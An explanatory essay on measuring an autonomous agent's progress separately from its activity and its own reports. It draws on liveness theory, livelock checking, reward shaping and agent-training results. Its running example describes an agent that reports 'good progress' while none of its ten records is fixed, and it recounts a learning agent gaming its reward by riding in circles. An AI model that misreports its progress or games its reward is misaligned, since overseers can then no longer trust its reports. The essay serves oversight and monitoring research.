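# Measuring an Autonomous Agent's Progress Independently of Its Activity and Its Reports

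## Being alive, being busy and getting closer to a goal

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. In most current agents, a large language model picks the next action. Suppose a company tells such an agent to repair ten records in a customer database, each with a postcode that does not match its city. An hour later the agent is still running, and its log holds four hundred steps of opening records, looking up addresses, drafting corrections and trying to save them. The database rejects every save because each record also lacks a country code. The agent has not detected the missing code, so it keeps rewriting the correction and trying again. Its latest message reads "Good progress, most records corrected," but all ten records are still faulty.

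Someone who checks on the agent at this point sees a running process, a long log and a cheerful message. They would see much the same from an agent that had repaired nine records. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026), a position paper about running coding agents unattended, describes a recurring design fault: a model that retries without any real check "looks busy and produces little". A measure of progress has to distinguish these two agents while both are still running.

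### The agent loop, and who ends it

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which is also at the core of other agents. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools. If the model requests a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model instead replies with a message to the user, the turn ends. A turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

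So the model ends the loop by writing a closing message, such as "I added the file you asked for", which is both a report and a stop signal. Nothing in the basic loop compares the files with the request. The model may run a test along the way, but the loop ends on the message whether or not it did. The database agent can therefore fail in two ways. It may write that the records are fixed and stop, or it may keep trying to save and never write a closing message. Even a full context window (the limit on how much text the model can take in at one time) need not end the run, because Codex automatically condenses a conversation that grows too long and then continues.

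Somebody therefore has to decide whether to let the agent continue, intervene or stop it, and a wrong decision can do harm in each case. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out, agents' actions use up real resources and can be hard or impossible to undo. Letting the agent run for another hour wastes money if its saves are refused, and damages the data if wrong saves are accepted. Stopping it too early could prevent it from finishing the task. An agent that takes fifty minutes to discover the missing country code and two more to repair all ten records looks the same at minute forty-nine as one that will never finish.

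A person can judge an agent's progress by watching every step, but this scales poorly. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, describes working with five to ten agents at a time and handing a task over completely only when he has a clear idea of its stopping conditions. Software can do some of the watching. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) presents LIVEPLAN, a monitor that follows a programming agent's steps as they happen, flags patterns such as repeated execution loops, and sends the agent advice. In Macedo's scheme, a person writes down the goal, a verification step and a stopping rule before the run starts, and every run must end in a named state: success, no-op (nothing needed doing), blocked, stalled or exhausted. Running out of budget never counts as success. Macedo read fifty loop designs from a public catalogue and classified them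 by hand, and 74 percent of them name their end states. But a rule that ends a run as "stalled" needs a definition of progress.

### Activity, self-report, goal state and progress

Activity is anything an agent does or consumes, whatever its effect on the goal. Examples are steps, tool calls, edits, log lines and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A self-report is the agent's own statement about its progress or completion. The database agent has taken four hundred steps and made one false self-report.

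The goal state is the condition of the world in which the task is done. For some tasks nobody can describe that condition precisely, but testing an agent's work requires such a description. Anthropic's definitions for evaluating agents require a task to have defined inputs and success criteria. Here the criterion is that all ten records pass the database's validation rule. A goal measure, Φ, is a number computed from the state of the world that expresses how much of the goal is met. Here Φ can be the number of records that pass, though most goals need a more careful formula. The goal-delta is the change in Φ between two moments, and progress is a positive goal-delta over a stated period. Φ was 0 when the agent started and is 0 an hour later, so the agent has made no progress in that hour. It has stalled, which means that it was active while Φ did not rise by at least a stated amount.

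Under this harsh definition, the agent that spends fifty minutes on a correct diagnosis has made no progress at minute forty-nine either, although most people would say it had made some. Its new knowledge counts only if someone has built a measure that credits it. The result also depends on the period measured, so the same run is a stall over fifty minutes but a complete success over fifty-two.

### Two meanings of "liveness"

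People who operate software use "liveness" to mean that a process is running and responding. Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, tests for this with a "liveness probe". Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes a supervising program that checks the container every ten seconds by default and restarts it after three failures in a row. If the check is a web request, any status code from 200 to 399 passes, whatever the response contains. If the check is a network connection, an open port is enough, even if the container closes the connection immediately. The documentation gives deadlock, where an application runs but cannot make progress, as a fault that such a probe could catch, but the probe catches it only if the deadlock also stops the process from answering. The database agent would pass because it answers every time.

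A process can also send a heartbeat, a short signal at regular intervals, without being probed. A missing heartbeat indicates a problem. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for a common format in which agents report their state to a server, uses this method. If an agent has declared a ten-second interval and the server receives nothing from it for twenty-five seconds, the server marks it "unreachable". Agents may not give themselves that label, since an agent that has crashed cannot report it. A passed probe and a punctual heartbeat are both evidence of operational liveness.

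In the theory of programs, liveness means that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave this idea an exact form. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of program states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β that brings the whole sequence into P:

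$$\forall \alpha \in S^{*}\;\; \exists \beta \in S^{\omega} : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

($S^{*}$ is the set of finite sequences of states, $S^{\omega}$ the set of infinite ones.) Therefore, no finite observation can refute a liveness property. Even a year of failed saves would not refute "All ten records eventually pass", because the agent might still succeed later. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) gives the everyday example of a driver at a red light that does not change, who cannot tell whether the light is slow or broken.

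Anyone deciding whether to stop an agent needs a condition that can fail in finite time, which means it needs a deadline. "At least one more record passes in every thirty minutes until all ten do" fails at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the failure. By Alpern and Schneider's criterion, that makes it a safety property, which forbids some bad thing, rather than a liveness property. An alarm that goes off when an agent has stalled for thirty minutes therefore formally checks a safety property, even if its maker calls it a liveness check.

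Some work on agents also uses liveness in the theorist's sense. *LoopSkill* (2026), which tests a tightly controlled workflow for coding agents, treats liveness as the workflow reaching its final step. No run reached that step within its 1,800-second limit, though strictly this refutes only the version of the property with a deadline. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly requires a robot's control program to reach one of its programmed outcomes. In this formal sense, progress can itself be the good thing that liveness requires. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is starvation freedom, in which a process makes progress infinitely often, so contrasting liveness with progress would make little sense there. The contrast is meaningful for operational liveness, because a process can be responding whether or not the goal is coming closer.

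### What each signal can separate

An agent can be dead, idle, busy but stalled, or advancing. An operator usually has some mix of four signals for telling which.

| Condition | Heartbeat | Activity count | Self-report | Goal-delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead: the process has ended | absent | flat | only old messages | zero |
| Idle: running, with no work in progress | present | flat | "waiting" or "finished", true or not | zero |
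| Busy but stalled | present | rising | anything, including "good progress" | zero or negative |
| Advancing | present | rising | usually "good progress" | positive |
| **The signal separates** | dead from the rest | dead and idle from stalled and advancing | as much as the agent's accuracy and honesty allow | advancing from the rest |

Only the goal-delta reliably separates the last two conditions. On its own it is a poor guide to action, because it is zero for dead agents, idle agents and many stalled ones. A dead agent needs to be restarted, an idle one needs work, and a stalled one needs to be helped or stopped. Heartbeat, activity count and goal-delta together identify all four conditions, so the activity count is still useful. The table assumes that only the agent changes the records. If a colleague repairs three of them by hand after the agent has crashed, the goal-delta is positive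 even though the agent is dead.

Self-reports are still useful because they can give reasons that the other signals lack. An agent may be waiting for a person's approval, or a model provider may have temporarily cut it off. A customer record would not show either. Gosmar and colleagues provide labels for both, and they leave "idle" and "busy" to the agent's own report because only the agent knows its capacity.

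Gosmar and colleagues also distinguish a running process from advancing work, and their draft includes an optional "stalled" state for agents that are alive without making progress. The agent must increase a counter after every finished step, such as querying the model, running a tool or sending a message. If a task is in progress and the counter does not change for longer than a declared time, the server marks the agent as stalled. This catches an agent whose main loop has frozen while a separate thread keeps sending heartbeats, a real fault that heartbeats alone would not reveal. It does not catch the database agent, which completes a step about every nine seconds, so its counter reaches four hundred without the server ever marking it as stalled. By the definitions above, the counter measures activity, although the draft calls it a measure of progress, and the agent supplies the number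 itself.

### Two claims in one thesis

The thesis that a progress signal must be an independent measurement of the goal contains two claims. The goal claim is that the signal must measure the state of the goal, not the agent's activity. The independence claim is that a process the agent does not control must take the measurement. Either claim can hold without the other.

If the database agent ran the validation rule every ten minutes and honestly wrote "0 of 10 repaired", it would be measuring progress toward the goal, but with no independence. The measurement would still be very useful, because an operator who read the same line six times would step in. Anthropic recommends this kind of measurement to people who build agents. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes its advice that agents should gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, such as tool results, to assess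 their progress. But the number depends on the agent's honesty and competence. The agent might, in good faith, run the rule on its own drafts instead of the live database.

A billing monitor could keep an exact token count that the agent cannot alter. The count would rise throughout the hour. It would help control spending, but it would contain no information about the records. To satisfy both claims, the company could schedule a job that applies the validation rule to the live database, using credentials the agent lacks. Even then, independence is a matter of degree, since the agent might still be able to change the rule.

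In Macedo's catalogue of fifty loops, 70 percent use a deterministic test or a fixed rule as the main check, and 78 percent use a single agent with no separate checker. At least 48 percent must therefore do both, which suggests that many people act on the goal claim but do less about the independence claim. These figures come from one author's reading of one catalogue, and in some cases the software around the agent may run the check.

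The division affects how experiments should be interpreted. Suppose a researcher stops accepting an agent's "done", runs a hidden set of tests instead, and gets better results. The researcher has changed both what is measured and who measures it. An agent that ran the same tests itself and reported the results honestly might have done as well. If so, the experiment supports the goal claim but not the independence claim.

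Separate checkers also have drawbacks, and an agent that reports accurately might not need them. The workflow in *LoopSkill* made it easier to see where a run had stopped, but each added role brought another precondition, and no run met them all.

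## Why a record of activity cannot prove progress

The goal claim, that a progress signal must measure the state of the goal, follows from comparing two runs. Suppose someone has filled in the missing country codes, so the database agent's corrections can now go through. The agent works on the live database in the live run, but in the copy run a wrong setting sends it to a test copy that holds the same ten records and returns the same replies. It takes the same steps both times, uses the same number of tokens and writes the same log, which doesn't include the database's address. Yet Φ, the number of live records that pass the validation rule, rises from 0 to 10 in the live run and stays at 0 in the copy run.

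Write $o(r)$ for the activity record of a run $r$. A monitor that works from activity alone is some rule $f$ that turns this record into a verdict, and equal records give equal verdicts:

$$o(\text{live}) = o(\text{copy}) \;\Rightarrow\; f(o(\text{live})) = f(o(\text{copy}))$$

Only one of the runs made progress, so the shared verdict is wrong for one of them. This holds whether $f$ is a threshold on tool calls or a language model that reads every line. A randomized monitor does no better. If it outputs "progress" with probability $p$ when given this log, it is wrong with probability $p$ in the copy run and $1-p$ in the live run. The two error rates add up to 1, as they would if the monitor guessed without reading the log.

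More logging helps only if the new lines differ between the runs. Logging the database's address would distinguish these two. In the original example, where the database refused every save, logging the refusals would have exposed the stall. But a refusal comes from outside the agent and gives some information about the goal's state, so a monitor that uses it no longer relies on activity alone.

Engineers who study fault diagnosis have an exact version of this argument. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) uses a definition from 1995, under which a fault is not diagnosable if two infinite runs show the same observable actions and only one of them contains the fault. Waiting longer doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) defines a system as not diagnosable if, for every delay Δ, some run that has continued for at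 least Δ after a fault has the same visible trace as some healthy run. Engineers can check a finite model for this mechanically. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) describes a "twin plant", a second model that tracks all pairs of runs with equal observations. Its size grows with the square of the original model's size, so the check takes polynomial time. Nobody has a complete finite model of a language-model agent at work on a live database, but one pair of runs with the same log, only one of which contains the fault, is enough to show that the log is inadequate.

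### When activity is enough

The argument assumes that two runs with the same activity can differ in goal state. That assumption fails on a conveyor where every cycle yields one finished part. Two runs with the same number of cycles have produced the same number of parts, so the cycle counter is a good goal measure and probably easier to use than counting parts. It stops being a good measure when the supply of blanks runs out or a worn cutter starts to spoil them. Relying on the counter therefore requires that someone has compared cycles with parts at least once and has a reason to think the relation still holds.

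A log can still support a good guess about progress, even though it cannot prove it. If 95 of every 100 runs with a certain log end in repaired records, a monitor that predicts progress from that log will be right 95 percent of the time. Researchers train monitors on activity this way, using true outcomes as labels. A log can also sometimes prove that there was no progress. If it is complete and contains no write command, and nobody else can write to the database, then Φ has not risen.

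### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

The live run and the copy run had both finished. While an agent is still running, the record also lacks whatever happens later in the run, which affects even a monitor that reads Φ directly.

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties. Its example of safety is partial correctness, which means that a program started with correct input cannot stop with the wrong output. An agent that retries forever meets this standard because it never stops, but it fails to terminate, and termination is Lamport's example of liveness. Alpern and Schneider later proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "The agent repairs all ten records and damages no others", repairing the ten is the liveness property and damaging no others is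 the safety property. Damage to another record happens at a specific moment, but the agent may fail to repair the ten without there being any moment at which it failed.

By the definition of liveness, no finite record of failure can refute the claim that the goal is eventually reached, though a finite record can confirm it, because the goal is reached once there are ten valid records. Alpern and Schneider allow the record to continue with any sequence of states, including sequences the program could never produce, so someone who knows what the program and its surroundings can do may be able to give up sooner. For example, there is no point in waiting if the agent has deleted the only copy of the records. But an operator rarely knows enough about an agent built on a language model to rule out a late success. Without that knowledge, the only practical course is to set a deadline.

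Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) observe that designers who write "eventually θ" often mean "θ within $k$ steps" for some unknown $k$, and that a liveness guarantee is often unacceptable without a bound on the wait. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) attributes the connection between deadlines and safety properties to the fact that time keeps advancing.

The value of $k$ can't be derived from logic, and adding a deadline doesn't make a bad signal informative. A monitor can check in finite time whether an agent makes at least one tool call in every thirty minutes, but the stalled database agent met that requirement the whole time. The deadline therefore has to apply to Φ rather than to tool calls.

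### Livelock and the states that count as progress

Before a program runs, its designer can examine every endless run the design permits, which no monitor can do during the run. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) describes a tool for this. The designer writes a simplified model of the system in which every variable and message queue is bounded. Such a model has finitely many states, so an endless run must revisit some of them, and a question about infinite behaviour becomes a search for cycles in a graph. In outline, SPIN first searches for suspicious states that the system can reach from its start, then for a path from each of these back to itself. If it finds such a path, it prints the whole run as a counterexample.

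Many systems are meant to run forever, so a cycle need not be a fault. A cycle is faulty if the system keeps acting without ever completing useful work, which is called livelock. (Network engineers also use the word for computers so busy receiving packets that they process none.) To detect livelock with SPIN, the designer must mark which states count as useful work. *Using SPIN*, a guide to the tool, explains that the designer does this by attaching a label beginning with "progress" to certain points in the model, and that SPIN then reports any endless cycle that passes none of them as a potential starvation loop. In temporal logic, the faulty pattern is $\Diamond\Box\,np$, which means that from some moment on, the run is always in unmarked states.

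The database agent makes a small example. Suppose faulty records keep arriving, so the work never ends, and the model has three states:

- Draft: the agent writes a correction, then goes to Save.
- Save: the agent submits the correction. If the database refuses it, the agent returns to Draft; if the database accepts it, the agent goes to Repaired.
- Repaired: the record passes the rule, and the agent goes to Draft with the next record.

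The designer marks Repaired as progress. SPIN accepts the cycle Draft, Save, Repaired, Draft because it passes through that state. But the agent can also go from Draft to Save and back to Draft without reaching Repaired, and SPIN reports this cycle. The designer might then let the agent hand a record to a person after three refusals and move on to the next. SPIN would still find a livelock in which the agent hands over every record, unless the designer also marks the hand-over as progress. Whether the hand-over should count as progress depends on what the company wants from the agent.

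Now suppose the designer marks Save as progress instead of Repaired. Every cycle in the three-state model passes through Save, so SPIN finds no error, although the agent's behaviour has not changed. The marks come from the specification, and watching the program cannot reveal where they belong. SPIN's manual page *progress* suggests places such as the point where a receiver accepts valid data. It also describes putting a pseudo-progress label on the loss of a message, so that SPIN ignores runs in which the channel loses messages forever. That is a legitimate way to exclude an uninteresting case, but it shows that a labelled event need not be progress. The step counter in Gosmar and colleagues' protocol in effect marks every completed step as progress.

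Most loop detectors for present-day agents have no marks of progress. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that analyses an agent's code without running it, and applies it to 6,549 repositories. The tool looks for feedback paths that can repeatedly reach costly or state-growing operations without an effective bound. This is useful, especially for controlling spending, but it concerns only whether a loop can run on. A loop with a firm limit of five hundred steps can still use them all without making progress.

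*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for detecting loops during a run, which flags an agent that makes the same tool call with the same arguments twice within $W$ steps. The rule would miss the database agent if it reworded its correction each time, and it would flag an agent that correctly checks every minute whether a long job has finished. The guide also lists a check for an agent whose state has not changed in $k$ steps. This comes closer to measuring progress, provided that "state" means the state of the records and not the agent's drafts, which keep changing.

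The meaning of "livelock" has shifted toward repetition. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) flags an episode as livelock when its tool calls repeat in a certain way. Of seven models, only Llama-3.1 was flagged in the legitimate control scenario, in a single episode. The flag shows that the model repeated itself in that episode, but calling it a livelock in SPIN's sense would also require knowing which states counted as useful work and whether the model ever reached them.

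### What a fairness assumption adds

The three-state model does not specify whether the database accepts any particular save. To prove that the agent eventually repairs a record, a designer must therefore assume that the database does not keep refusing saves forever. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) arranges the possible assumptions by strength, meaning how many runs they exclude.

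The weakest of these assumptions is confusingly called progress. It means that a system able to take a step will eventually take some step, so it is an assumption about activity. Hardly any liveness property holds without it, but an agent that retries forever fully satisfies it.

Fairness assumptions are much stronger. Weak fairness requires an action to occur eventually if it stays possible without interruption. Strong fairness requires this even when the possibility is interrupted, as long as it keeps returning. In the model, acceptance is possible in Save but not in Draft, so an endless series of refusals interrupts the possibility at every other step. Weak fairness permits such a series, but strong fairness rules it out. A designer who assumes strong fairness for acceptance can therefore prove that the agent eventually repairs a record. The proof is valid, but it doesn't help an operator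 whose database will refuse every save.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner call such a result a conditional guarantee and accept that it can be useful. A protocol that resends a message until it receives an acknowledgement can't succeed over a channel that loses everything, so its designers assume the channel will sometimes work and check the rest of the logic. They object to making this assumption by default. In their example, Bob keeps telephoning Alice, who could pick up at any time but always does something else, such as eating an apple. Assuming fairness implies that Bob and Alice will eventually talk, but van Glabbeek and Höfner write that there is "nothing in our understanding of the physical universe that supports" the belief that enough attempts must bring success.

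Justness is a more modest assumption than fairness. It says that once a step is possible, at least one of the components it needs will eventually take part in some step. For example, if Cateline wants to eat a croissant in Paris, an endless series of phone calls in London can't stop her. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (van Glabbeek, 2019) compares two short programs. Program P has two independent parts, one of which sets $x$ to 1 while the other adds 1 to $y$ forever. Program Q is a single loop that chooses in each round between adding 1 to $y$ and, if $x$ is still 0, setting it to 1. In both, $y$ must reach 7 if the program keeps taking steps. Although the two programs have the same diagram of states and transitions, justness guarantees that $x$ reaches 1 only in P. Q needs a fairness assumption because its loop may choose $y$ every time.

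The database agent resembles Q, with its retries corresponding to $y$ and a repaired record to $x = 1$. A refusal involves both the agent and the database, the components an acceptance would need, so refusals can continue forever without violating justness.

One defence of fairness is probabilistic. If every attempt has the same positive chance of success, however small, then success is certain in the long run. But van Glabbeek replies that the chance may stay positive and still shrink too fast. Suppose attempt number $n$ succeeds with probability $1/(n+1)^2$. The chance that no attempt ever succeeds is

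$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right)=\frac{1}{2}$$

so half of all such agents would retry forever. An agent whose context fills up with its own failed attempts might plausibly behave a little like this, though the numbers here are only an illustration.

A referee of van Glabbeek's paper objected that a shrinking chance means the system has changed state, and that a good model should show the change. A model of the database agent would then need separate states for records with and without a country code. If the agent never adds the code, no path leads from a record without one to Repaired. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that even the strongest fairness assumption can't prove that a system will reach a goal if the system can enter a state from which the goal is unreachable, so the proof correctly fails in this finer model. The referee seems right that the finer model is better.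 But to draw it, the designer would already have to know that the database requires a country code, and they could not have learned that from the agent's four hundred attempts to save without seeing the database's replies.

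## How to measure movement toward a goal

In June 1949 Alan Turing wrote a three-page paper on how to check a program that calculates factorials by repeated addition. Wiedijk's *A large routine* finds in it the main ideas that program verification still relies on. An invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, proves that the program's result is correct. A variant, or ranking function, is a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever, which proves that the loop ends.

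### Quantities that must run out

Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* restates Turing's program for Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. The outer loop runs while a counter $r$ is below $n$, and its invariant is that the variable $u$ holds the factorial of $r$. The ranking function is $n - r$. Each pass adds 1 to $r$, so $n - r$ falls by 1 until it reaches 0 and the loop stops. Then $r$ equals $n$, so $u$ holds the factorial of $n$. The proof needs the ranking function to rule out looping forever and the invariant to rule out stopping with the wrong number.

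In 1967 Robert Floyd generalized the method. The falling quantity can be anything with an order in which nothing can fall forever, such as a pair of counters. Suppose the database agent must hand a record to a person after three refused saves. The pair (records still open, attempts left on the current record) starts at (10, 3). The first refusal lowers it to (10, 2). A third refusal or an accepted save closes the record and gives (9, 3), which is lower because the first number is compared first. The agent therefore stops after at most thirty attempted saves, but the proof does not show how many records it repairs.

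An even simpler ranking function is the agent's remaining token budget. It falls at every step, and the run ends when it reaches zero, even if some records are still faulty. The number of faulty records measures progress toward the goal, but it stays the same when a save is refused, so it isn't a ranking function for this agent. On a real task, a measure of progress usually isn't guaranteed to fall, so the evaluator has to check whether it does.

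### The share of checks passed

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, built such a measure in order to train agents. Their tasks come with acceptance checks, which are small programs that each test one fact about the state of the environment. Normally these run once, at the end, to decide whether the agent succeeded. Ma and colleagues also run them after every turn. If a task has $K$ checks, and $C_m(s)$ is 1 when check $m$ passes in state $s$ and 0 when it fails, then

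$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K} C_m(s)$$

The goal-delta of turn $t$ is $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$. In one of their examples, a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the alarms called Gym and Work switched off, which makes three checks. Reading the list of alarms leaves Φ at 0. Moving the wake-up alarm raises it to 1/3, and switching off Gym raises it to 2/3. A wrong edit can make a check fail again and lower Φ. For the database agent, the ten records supply ten checks, so Φ is the earlier count of valid records divided by ten. (The PushBench experiments use a plain count of verified items.)

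Ma and colleagues leave out any check that already passes at the start, so that Φ begins at 0. Φ therefore misses some kinds of damage. If the database agent repairs all ten records but deletes an eleventh customer's telephone number, Φ is still 1. In their training, a separate outcome reward covers this by requiring every acceptance check to pass, including those left out of Φ. A monitor that uses Φ without that reward needs a second list of things that were right at the start and must stay right, which is the "damages no others" half of the goal.

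The formula also gives every check the same weight and ignores their order. If a task has nine easy checks and one hard one, and the agent passes the easy ones first, Φ is already 0.9 when the hard work begins. Whether Φ is rising or falling is therefore more trustworthy than its size, which doesn't show how much of the effort is over or when the task will finish.

Here is a small run with made-up numbers. Five records are faulty, the country codes are in place, and the agent takes six steps.

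| Step | What the agent does | Tokens so far | Φ | Goal-delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | Reads the five records | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Repairs record A | 7,000 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | Repairs record B | 10,000 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 4 | Runs a bulk edit that spoils record A | 15,000 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | Repairs record A again | 18,000 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 6 | Reads all five records again | 24,000 | 0.4 | 0 |

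Token use rises at every step, including the harmful one. The six goal-deltas add up to 0.4, which is correct because two of the five records are now valid. The rises alone add up to 0.6, so anyone who counts only the rises credits the agent twice for record A. If the agent repeats steps 4 and 5 a hundred more times, the rises add up to 20.6, while Φ never goes above 0.4.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

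Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning in 1998 to teach a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. This method has a program try actions and adjust its behaviour to collect more reward. In early experiments, they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point. If the circle is forty metres across and the goal is far off, each lap brings the bicycle about forty metres closer and then takes it the same distance back. The program collects a reward for the first half of the lap and loses nothing on the second.

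A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. Their answer uses a function Φ of the state, called a potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, $F$ is exactly the goal-delta. With γ below 1 it is slightly harsher: an agent that sits still at Φ = 0.4 with γ = 0.95 receives 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.02 per step.

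Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each state in the middle appears twice with opposite signs. The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on down the line, like the sections of a folding telescope. Only the two ends remain. If the agent returns to where it started, the total is zero for γ = 1, and zero or less for γ below 1 when Φ is never negative. The bicycle earns nothing by circling, and the database agent earns nothing by spoiling record A and repairing it.

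By the theorem, adding $F$ to a task's ordinary reward does not change which policies (rules for choosing actions) are best, and a bonus of any other form would change the best policy in at least one possible environment. For tasks that end, the first result also requires Φ to be zero in every final state. Otherwise $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ is left over, and it depends on where the agent stopped.

The theorem holds for any potential, so it gives no reason to think that Φ measures the goal. Even if Φ were unrelated to the goal, such as the number of vowels in the customers' names, the best policies would be unchanged, because the ordinary reward still determines them. A learner might take far longer to find them, however. The theorem shows how to reward changes in Φ without encouraging cycles. An operator who watches Φ to decide whether to stop an agent usually has no ordinary reward to correct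 a bad choice of Φ.

### Training an agent on goal-deltas

Ma and colleagues knowingly break the condition about final states. If they obeyed it, the total for every attempt at a task would be the outcome reward minus a constant, and it would no longer matter how much a failed attempt had finished. They want it to matter. The usual training method they build on, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task, eight in their setup, scores each 1 or 0 for success or failure, and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. If all eight fail, all eight are average, and the model learns nothing from them. Ma and colleagues instead score an attempt as

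$$S = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$$

where $R$ is the outcome, 1 or 0, and $c$ is 0.5. They prove that any success still outscores any failure by at least 1, and that the best policies stay the same whenever some policy can complete the task every time.

If no policy can complete the task reliably, partial work may score higher on average than occasional full completion. An agent that always repairs exactly nine of the ten records averages 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Another agent repairs all ten in a quarter of its attempts, scoring 1.5 each time, and none in the rest, so it averages 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The training would favour the first agent, though it never completes the task. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and regard it as the purpose of scoring partial completion. A company that wants its records fixed would probably agree with them, but one launching a rocket would not, because a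 partly completed launch is of little use.

They also credit each turn with what the run earns from that turn onward: $G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$. In the alarm task, suppose an attempt reads the list, moves the wake-up alarm, switches off Gym, and then declares completion with Work still on. The four turns receive 0.333, 0.333, 0.167 and 0, so the premature declaration gets the least. Reading the list changed nothing but gets as much credit as the edit that followed, so the method does not penalize an agent for reading before it acts. This works because the credit is calculated after the run ends. Someone watching live at the first turn sees a goal-delta of zero and cannot yet tell useful reading from aimless reading.

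Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with three training runs per method. The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed.

| Training signal | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 66.32 | 72.79 | 75.00 |
| Outcome only (best of four methods) | 67.46 | 76.96 | 78.45 |
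| Outcome plus final Φ, same credit for every turn | 65.40 | 74.78 | 76.41 |
| Outcome plus goal-deltas, credited to turns (ProCredit) | 71.53 | 78.15 | 78.65 |

The methods in the bottom two rows give a run the same total score, but only one credits the model at the turn where Φ changed. That method scored 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points higher. Using the final Φ alone gave no consistent gain over plain GRPO, so the timing of changes in Φ provided useful information that its final value did not.

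ProCredit's advantage over the best outcome-only method shrinks from 4.1 points for the smallest model to 0.2 for the largest, and its 1.2-point advantage for the middle model is well within the variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues attribute the shrinking advantage to larger models failing less often, which leaves less for partial credit to recover. ProCredit also came first at all three sizes on a harder set of 417 tasks that included apps absent from training. It beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points in a second environment, ToolSandbox, but that test had only 21 tasks, so each difference amounts to less than one task.

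The method can measure progress only as finely as its checks allow. Among groups in which every attempt failed, 54.9 percent at the smallest size and 38.6 percent at the middle size contained attempts that differed in measured progress (Φ). In the rest, every attempt had the same Φ, either because they had all got equally far or because the checks were too coarse to separate them. Ma and colleagues note that when a task has one or two checks, the method falls back to comparing whole runs.

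One of their side results was that discounting later rewards taught the models to finish sooner but complete fewer tasks. With γ = 0.95 instead of 1, each extra turn took 5 percent off the credit that earlier turns got for later rewards, and completion rates fell by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in order of model size. At the middle size, success on the hard tasks fell from 19.4 to 9.8 percent, while success on the easy ones fell only from 95.2 to 88.6 percent.

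### Effort, belief and goals that never finish

Researchers tried to quantify goal completion well before language-model agents. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) does this for belief-desire-intention agents, an older design in which the program keeps explicit lists of its beliefs, goals and adopted plans. The paper's example is a Mars rover that has to measure a rock, drive to a canyon and survey it.

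Harland and colleagues calculate effort and accomplishment separately. For effort, they divide the amount of each resource used by the amount used plus the amount still needed, then average the results. At one point the rover has used 1 drill bit, 40 units of memory and 150 seconds. It is 49.6 percent complete if the remaining plan is the one that uses the fewest resources, and 28.6 percent if it is the one that uses the most. They don't treat this figure as a direct measure of progress, because an agent may consume a lot and achieve little. If the database agent keeps using tokens without repairing any of the ten records, and the repairs would still take another 100,000 tokens, its figure rises toward 100 percent. It is 50 percent complete after using 100,000 tokens and 90 percent complete after using 900,000.

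The effort figure can also drop when nothing has gone wrong. Late in the rover's run, it is 88.6 percent, measured on the plan that takes the least effort. It falls to 58.3 percent when the rover decides to use its drill instead of its thermal camera on the next target, because the rover now needs a drill bit it hadn't planned for.

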